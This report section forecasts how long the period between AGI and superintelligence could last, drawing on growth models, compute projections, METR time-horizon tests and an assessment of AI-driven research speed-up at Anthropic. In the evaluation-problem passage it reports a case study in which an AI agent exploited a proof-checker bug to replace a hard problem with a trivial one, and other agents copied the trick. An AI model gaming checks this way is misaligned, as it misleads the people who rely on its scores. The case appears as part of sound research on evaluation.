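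Because these inputs are so uncertain, a simulation that gives some outcome a 40% probability mostly reflects what its makers believe. The models are more useful for showing which beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, the period could still be going in 2041 only if a low $r$ coincided with a marked slowdown in the growth of compute, or if some part of research could not be automated for a decade. For the period to end within a year of full automation, AI's research taste would have to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, without experiments requiring much more hardware.

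Better data could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues most want AI companies to publish how fast software efficiency is growing inside their labs, how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ho and Whitfill also suggest experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each team discovers.

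## Routes from AGI to superintelligence and what could slow them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes a company could take to turn a system as able as the median person into one that beats tens of thousands of experts: scaling up existing AI, finding a new kind of AI, organising many AIs into collectives, and having AI improve AI. Growth models leave out these routes and reduce AI progress to a few numbers. A company can pursue several routes at once, and progress on one helps the others. Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions but leave open whether each would halt progress for years or only slow it.

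### Why AI might not stop at the human level

The argument that AI would pass the human level starts from differences between software and brains. Training a second human expert takes as long as training the first, but a company that has trained one AI specialist can run ten thousand copies as soon as it has enough computers. More computing power also lets an AI think faster, remember more and take in more at once. Current models can already read several books in seconds. An AI can move to better hardware when its machine wears out. Copies can share experience directly, even by averaging the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, while people have to put what they know into words.

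More computing power increases these advantages but doesn't improve human brains. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AIs are counted along with single systems.

The best reply to this argument is that copying and speed multiply what an AI can already do but may not give it abilities it lacks. Human organisations do well partly because their members know different things, whereas ten thousand copies of one model may all fail on the same problems. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people have to build rich internal models of the world and of each other because they communicate so slowly, and that machines that exchange data quickly may never need to. Companies can partly address these limits by training copies to specialise in different areas, but a single weakness shared by all the copies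 could still delay superintelligence for a long time. The argument from digital advantages is therefore good evidence that AI will pass the human level in many areas, but weaker evidence that superintelligence will follow soon.

### The four routes

Scaling up means using larger models, more data and more computing power. Performance has improved fairly predictably as these inputs grew. One theory is that intelligence is a kind of search, and more computing power allows more of it. However, brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, and even chess engines win by ignoring unpromising moves. Today's models do better when given more time to reason, but the gains level off fairly quickly, so a single model might stop improving even while computing power keeps growing.

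A new paradigm could remove such limits. Today's models learn mostly by predicting text, go through further training, and then stop learning. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this approach needs additions even to reach AGI, such as the ability to keep learning while in use. They treat these additions as evolution of the current paradigm because many researchers are already working on them. A new paradigm would be something like hardware that imitates neurons, or models that learn by trial and error from the beginning. Nobody can forecast when such a shift will come or how much it will help.

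In the third route, AGIs that aren't individually brilliant could form a collective that outperforms each of them, much as a research institute solves problems that no single scholar could. A company might design such a collective, or one might emerge from a market in which AI agents buy and sell services. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only a few people, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the number of AIs the world can run might grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand AGIs would become more than 15 million in three years. It's unclear how much smarter the group would get. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and little from real specialisation.

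Growth models describe recursive improvement, but they concentrate on AI writing better code and designs. AI can also improve the data that its successors learn from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used search to find better moves than its neural network first suggested, trained the network on them, and repeated the process until its play was superhuman, without changing its design. A third mechanism is division of labour. Einstein could not have derived general relativity, however many books he had, if he had also needed to grow his own food. Specialist AIs save resources, which support more AIs and further specialisation.

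### How long scaling can last

Scaling is the only route with a long record to extrapolate from. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, hardware investment about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold a year.

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

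At a rounded-down estimate of ten-fold growth a year, effective compute would be 100,000 times larger in December 2031 than in December 2026. It is uncertain how much this would increase AI's capability. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute, AI would advance one step a year. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow ten-fold a year.

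Investment is the factor least likely to last. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025, rising by another 75% in 2026. If spending instead grew 2.5-fold a year from 2025, it would reach about $39 trillion in 2030, roughly a third of the current world economy. Companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own balance sheets, so the build-out also depends on the returns investors expect. Bank of America forecasts data centre spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028*. Those figures imply growth of about 1.45-fold a year.

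The IEA's November 2026 outlook points to even slower growth. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook puts spending at $4 trillion by 2030. Over five years that averages $800 billion a year, less than Bank of America's figure for 2026 alone, though the two figures may cover different things. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the outlook has data centres using about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. That is slightly above the agency's earlier projection of 950 and about double the 485 they used in 2025. The earlier projection had electricity use by AI-focused data centres tripling over those five years, which is growth of about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025.

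Equipment shortages are the main reason to expect a slowdown. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, lists waits of two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory, and notes that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. The IEA expects fast memory for AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. It also thinks growth could speed up after 2030, once investment has eased these shortages.

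The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 100,000-fold if each pace continued. The electricity case assumes that computing per unit of electricity improves as fast as computing per dollar.

| Case | Hardware × investment × algorithms | Growth per year | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past decade's rates | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11.3-fold | 4.8 years |
| Spending grows at Bank of America's pace | 1.5 × 1.45 × 3 | 6.5-fold | 6.1 years |
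| AI electricity use triples every five years | 1.5 × 1.25 × 3 | 5.6-fold | 6.7 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5 × 1 × 3 | 4.5-fold | 7.7 years |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms slow down | 1.5 × 1 × 1.5 | 2.3-fold | 14.2 years |

Shortages of money and power alone would thus add one to three years to the roughly five that this gain would otherwise take. It would be delayed until 2041 only if algorithmic progress slowed too. This could happen if much of the measured progress came from ever larger training runs, because flat spending would then slow algorithmic progress as well. But algorithms may also be improving faster than 3-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of 6-fold, at which effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in just over five years even with flat spending.

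The hardware factor has the longest record, but it may overstate the gains from future chips. As models grow, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a smaller share of their raw speed goes to useful work.

### Seven frictions

The cost of scaling is one of the seven frictions. The others affect the routes differently.

| Friction | Routes it slows most | What might overcome it |
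|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Scaling | Data from simulations, practice and AI's own best work |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Scaling, large collectives | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Neural networks of today's kind are not enough | Scaling | New paradigms, which weaker AI could help find |
| Research gets harder | New paradigms, recursive improvement | Many more AI researchers |
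| AI can't form new concepts (the "abstraction barrier") | Scaling, recursive improvement | Learning from direct experience, possibly collectives |
| No one can measure superhuman ability well (the "evaluation problem") | Recursive improvement, collectives | Automated tests, AI that monitors AI |
| Governments or companies slow AI down | All four | Economic and military competition |

#### Training data

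Models need more text than people write. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues have estimated that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and there is evidence that naively training models on their own output makes them stop improving and even get worse. One way around this is the AlphaZero method, which uses computing power to improve a model's output and then trains the next model on the improved version.

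According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun in the past year to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more. These stages often use artificial practice tasks and carefully selected data, so a shortage of text is unlikely to stop AI progress overall. It could still prolong particular weaknesses, because practice works best where a computer can check the answer or simulate the world accurately. Common-sense reasoning has improved more slowly than mathematics and coding, which fits this pattern but doesn't establish the cause.

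#### Slow experiments in the physical world

Thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of an organism, and nobody can yet simulate complex organisms or long-run weather precisely enough to replace observation. If progress towards superintelligence depends on experiments on processes like these, AI can't improve AI any faster than those experiments allow.

Chips show this most clearly, because an AI might design a better one quickly, but a factory still has to make it. The waits for memory and power equipment show how slow hardware production is. Research on AI software is much less exposed to such delays because its experiments run on computers. A computer can check almost all the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) or translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language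 in under two weeks. The main exception is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, because laboratories have to test its proposals.

DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires the AI to outperform the experts in perhaps a tenth of the time. No AI could do this on a question such as whether a drug prevents relapses over five years, so the definition, read strictly, would rule out superintelligence altogether. If the AI only has to outperform experts who wait just as long for results, then slow experiments delay the benefits of superintelligence far more than its arrival.

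#### New concepts

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because a being with experience must first connect symbols to the physical world. Today's models inherit ideas such as force and causality from human writing. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI given what Einstein knew in the early 1900s could find the theory. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not do this yet.

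The pre-Newtonian example is a little unfair, since it requires one model to repeat what took human society centuries. Hassabis's version is fairer because Einstein needed less than ten years for general relativity. Such a discovery therefore falls within what a superintelligence must beat under DeepMind's definition.

Recent mathematics gives partial evidence against the barrier. AI has proved things that no human had managed to prove, so it can do more than repeat human work. But these proofs answer questions that people had already posed, mostly in terms that people had already defined. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes exploring an existing space of ideas from creating a new one, and Genewein and colleagues consider AI's achievements so far to be mainly exploration. Nobody has shown that AI can't create a new space. Genewein and colleagues also point out that even if single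 models can't, a collective of them might still become superintelligent. This claim needs more support than they give it, because a million copies of a model that lacks a concept may all continue to lack it.

#### The remaining frictions

Today's neural networks still make things up, follow malicious instructions hidden in text, and are poor at learning how to act from records of what others did. If these faults turn out to be fundamental, progress would have to wait for a new paradigm. But they have become less severe with each generation of models, so extending the current paradigm may be enough.

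AI becomes harder to evaluate as it improves. Developers improve AI by measuring it, and once it outperforms people, they can no longer check it against human answers. AI that optimises for a faulty measure may exploit the fault. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. In a self-improvement loop, the same kind of error could raise scores without real progress. Developers could instead use scientific discoveries as the measure, but these come too rarely to guide training quickly.

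Genewein and colleagues are fairly optimistic that AI could keep up as research gets harder. Maintaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work. Ten-fold annual growth in effective compute would allow the same increase in a little over a year, or in about two years if spending stayed flat. However, this comparison is too generous, because 18 times the researchers only kept chips improving at the old pace. Achieving decades of progress in a few years would take many more. Returns to research measure whether AI labour can grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

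A deliberate slowdown could follow an accident, a public backlash or new licensing rules. It is the only obstacle that could block every route at once. Competition between states makes a slowdown less likely, since a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

### Thorstad's objection to runaway growth

A self-improvement loop could in theory produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising as AI improves. In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad criticized the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He finds the growth it assumes implausible because ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has historically brought much slower gains in what computers can do. Genewein and colleagues cite him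 in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and add that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-curve long before it approaches infinity.

Their discussion of AI researchers answers part of this, since research can get much harder and still speed up if its workforce grows fast enough. A second answer is that superintelligence is a fixed level, so a slowdown that starts after AI has passed it comes too late to lengthen the intermediate period. Growth also doesn't have to be hyperbolic to reach that level, since ordinary exponential growth in effective compute might be enough. Neither answer refutes Thorstad's point that exponential growth in inputs can produce slow gains. Nobody knows how many steps in capability separate AGI from superintelligence, but if there are many and each needs ten times the effective compute of the last, the period could last a decade even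 without any single obstacle.

### Which frictions would lengthen the period

A friction that slows progress before AGI delays the start of the period but doesn't necessarily lengthen it. Missing pieces in today's paradigm and the shortage of training text would mainly have this effect. They could even shorten the period, because companies would keep buying chips during the delay. At the past decade's rates, a three-year delay would give the first AGI about fifty times as much physical computing power to run on.

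Shortages of power, memory and capital could come before or after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, they will fall between AGI and superintelligence and might lengthen that period by one to three years. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, manufacturers may have already relieved the worst of them. For as long as it lasted, a deliberate slowdown would delay AGI if it came first, or lengthen the period if it came after AGI.

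The evaluation problem and the abstraction barrier are the most likely technical causes of a period lasting many years, because both become most serious once AI has learned what people can teach it and its work goes beyond what they can check. AI could then match the median person early, become superhuman wherever computers can check its work, and advance elsewhere only as fast as experiments allow. Neither has yet visibly slowed AI as a whole. The abstraction barrier could delay superintelligence until 2041 only if it held for collectives as well as single models, and if no one found a way before then for AI to learn new concepts from raw experience.

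## Tests of how much AI can do alone

If AI improves much more slowly at open-ended work than at coding, the period between AGI and superintelligence could last for years. Tests give some idea of how far apart AI's abilities in these two areas are now. The best-known tests come from METR, which gives AI agents tasks to finish without human help and compares the results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks.

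### How METR measures a time horizon

Most test scores are hard to interpret. If a model scores halfway between guessing and expert performance, the score doesn't show what work it could do. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check for cheating by the agent. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's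 length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is a convenient example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so $(137/25)^k$ must equal 4, which makes $k$ about 0.81. The formula then gives the rest of the curve.

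| Length of task for a skilled person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 8 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because halving a task's length improves the odds of success only about 1.8-fold. It therefore takes about two and a half halvings to get from even odds to four to one. By the same formula, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

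A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an experienced employee's daily work. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they need longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with complete instructions and a result that software can check. Horizons are many times shorter on real work at OpenAI and Google, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026).

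### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Within a year, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them and had to estimate the rest.

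Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. The test had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

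METR then built a harder set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half working days, not the "work week" some press accounts reported. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

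An increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months means a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than every 3.6 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that progress has been clearly faster than the old pace of doubling every seven months.

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, around the autumn of 2028. At the old pace, they would reach that length in mid-2030. An AI that can do a year of one person's work would still be far from outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts. But either pace would produce such an AI before 2031, so if the intermediate period lasts well into the 2030s, the cause will probably lie outside the kind of work METR's software can score.

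### How far to trust the trend

The human times are a weak input. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of those in the new suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis to see how much errors in the human times matter. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them makes the horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

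The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the models equally shifts the whole trend up or down but doesn't change its slope. At the current pace, even a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than the measured trend.

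Other choices of method matter more as models near the top of the test. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. In *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, the research writer Nathan Witkin criticises how METR collected its data on human completion times and raises the possibility that models had seen some of the tasks in training.

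Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examines whether each doubling of task length is an equally large step in difficulty. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress before 2025 less impressive than it looked on METR's chart. It doesn't weaken the recent trend in the same way, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, and Fithian finds that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling beyond that point.

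The time horizon may stop being informative once it reaches a few weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, while teams nearly always divide up a year-long project. Most large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could complete projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces, and there would be few longer tasks left for them to fail at.

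Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a team also rely on a shared sense of the whole project, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that sense might take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. This measure would be more relevant to superintelligence, which DeepMind defines by comparison with large groups, but METR would have to pay whole teams to do the tasks so that it could time them.

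In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours. By March, she expected more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is much closer to her January guess, although the new tasks may be harder than the ones she had in mind.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR also added tasks that software can't score. These tasks resemble parts of AI research in which people must decide what is worth doing and may not learn for months whether they chose well.

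In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal writes that none were good enough for METR to use. Both add that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

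These results are compatible if a design can pass the bar and still not be worth building. They don't support the summary at the top of Faisal's article, that no model cleared the bar. The lack of usable designs is also hard to judge without knowing how many METR would accept from people working under the same conditions, since researchers reject many of each other's ideas. The grades showed real improvement over the year, and that change is at least as informative as the number of usable designs.

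In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Unlike the coding tests, this task takes little time and no special tools, so the models can't have done worse because they struggle with long tasks. But philosophy has no answer key, so a test like this has to use human judgement as its standard, which may favour people. Similarly, a model can lose marks on CogGym by being right where people are wrong.

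Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but there are few such tasks, and progress on them is difficult to quantify. Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, told MIT Technology Review that such work is much harder to study than work with checkable answers, and he expects trends in it to remain difficult to establish.

METR's tests of Mythos 5 in June had a similar result. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

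The most likely reason for the gap is that training by practice works best where a computer can check each attempt, and no computer can quickly check a research direction that might produce results next year. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth measure, in which models couldn't use outside tools, though the data were too limited to rule out acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

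### Trials with software developers

Tests of AI working alone can't measure how much it helps people who work with it. METR studied this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

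The slowdown was surprising because models at the time had horizons of around an hour. To look for an explanation, METR tested agents on tasks from the same kind of large open-source project (*Research Update*, 2025). The agents did much worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when software checked only that the code ran correctly. Code that passes every automatic test can still lack documentation or ignore a project's conventions, and somebody then has to spend time fixing it. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would also reject many solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding test.

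The 2025 trial is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since. METR's *Progress Report December–February* (2026) describes a follow-up trial whose data suggest that newer models make developers materially faster. But METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI.

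This can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes each and doesn't help with the other six, so the total falls from ten hours to seven. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no speed-up.

Many developers now also run several agents at once. Suppose three agents each spend two hours on a different task that the developer could do in one. If each task is timed separately, AI appears to double the time needed, but the developer finishes all three in two hours instead of three. Both problems make AI look less useful than it is, and both get worse as AI improves because more developers refuse to work without it.

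Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and the developers studied in 2025 had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The gains are probably real by now, but neither the trial nor the survey measures them well. In both, people also chose the tasks and checked the results, so AI could speed up their work a lot and still have weak judgement.

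### Months or years

METR's tests rank models well on work with checkable answers, but they can't yet show how long AI's judgement will take to catch up. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The table shows how long the weaker skill would take to reach the stronger skill's current level, which depends on how fast the weaker skill is improving.

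| Today's gap in horizons | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 year | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 100-fold | 2 years | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3 years | 5.8 years | 10 years |

A hundredfold gap between AI's coding ability and its judgement means that judgement lags by two years if it improves as fast as coding, and by more than six if it doubles only once a year. In the slower case, AI's judgement would not reach the level of today's coding ability until 2033.

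METR has some evidence that different skills improve at similar rates. In 2025 it compared nine benchmarks, covering areas such as scientific reasoning, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found that time horizons in most of them were growing about as fast as in software. But it's fairly easy to tell whether a car has stayed on the road or a robot has picked up a cup, so the finding may not apply to skills that are harder to judge, such as choosing a research direction.

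Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, where slow progress would be most expected. He expects that four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks, and that better learning algorithms could do so in as little as one year.

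Todd's case is good evidence that AI's judgement is still improving, but weaker evidence that it will soon catch up in the areas that matter most for the intermediate period. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, and research taste is what separates an Automated Coder from an SAR. If research taste lags, AI could write nearly all of a company's code for years while people still decide what to build.

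AI may not need human-level judgement to make fast progress. An agent that can run a thousand small experiments can choose many of them badly and still find improvements. This works only when experiments take little time and compute and give clear results, so it would help more with finding efficient algorithms than with deciding which abilities a model lacks.

The grades for evaluation design are among the few direct measurements of such judgement over time, but there are only two of them, on a coarse scale. The move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" took about a year, and nobody knows how many more steps of that size separate a borderline design from one as good as the best researchers would produce. Repeating the task would help. If METR's staff are regularly using evaluations designed by AI at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue for a lag of many years. If the grades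 are still borderline by then, while horizons on checkable tasks have grown another tenfold, the case for a long intermediate period will be much stronger.

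## Measurements from inside AI companies

Models can speed up an AI company's research even if they choose research directions badly, because people can choose the directions. Tests of AI working alone don't measure this speedup, so better evidence is how fast the company's own models improve, how its staff use AI, and how often AI finishes the work staff give it. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let outsiders see some of this data. The results appear to conflict, since Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours.

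### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has published. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't use those models.

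Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), known as AECI. An index like this puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Each model gets a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

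$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, from a large table of results. Suppose that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and that $a$ is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should then score 50%, a model at 150 should score 73%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. Near the top of one benchmark, a harder one takes over, so the scale can keep rising after models have mastered the older tests.

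METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old pace. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

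These assumptions matter because capability has no natural unit. Nobody can check directly whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. If the same improvement adds more points near the top of the scale, steady progress looks like acceleration.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks and so inflate its own index.

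These estimates differ enough to imply substantially different lengths for the intermediate period. At the past decade's rates, effective compute would take 4.8 years to grow 100,000-fold. The table shows how long the same gain would take at each estimated pace, assuming that index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute and that the pace then stays constant.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Time for a 100,000-fold gain |
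|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 4.8 years |
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 | 4.3 years |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 3.4 years |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 2.5 years |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 | 1.6 years |

A one-time jump would shorten the period much less than a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview made such a jump plausible, because leaks suggested that it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If Anthropic had just used more compute than usual on it, later models might have returned to the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump, but he argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. In the weeks before METR's figure of 1.9, Anthropic's own documents had given figures of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. METR was also confident that faster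 growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may still explain some of it.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they say this figure is substantially uncertain. They think other factors played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

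Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the public version. Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might hold back further progress. This second omission matters because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can examine the trend in the index, but they have to trust METR on why it changed and whether it will continue. METR says the redactions cover most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

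Publishing all the evidence might not settle the disagreement. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's staff about how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

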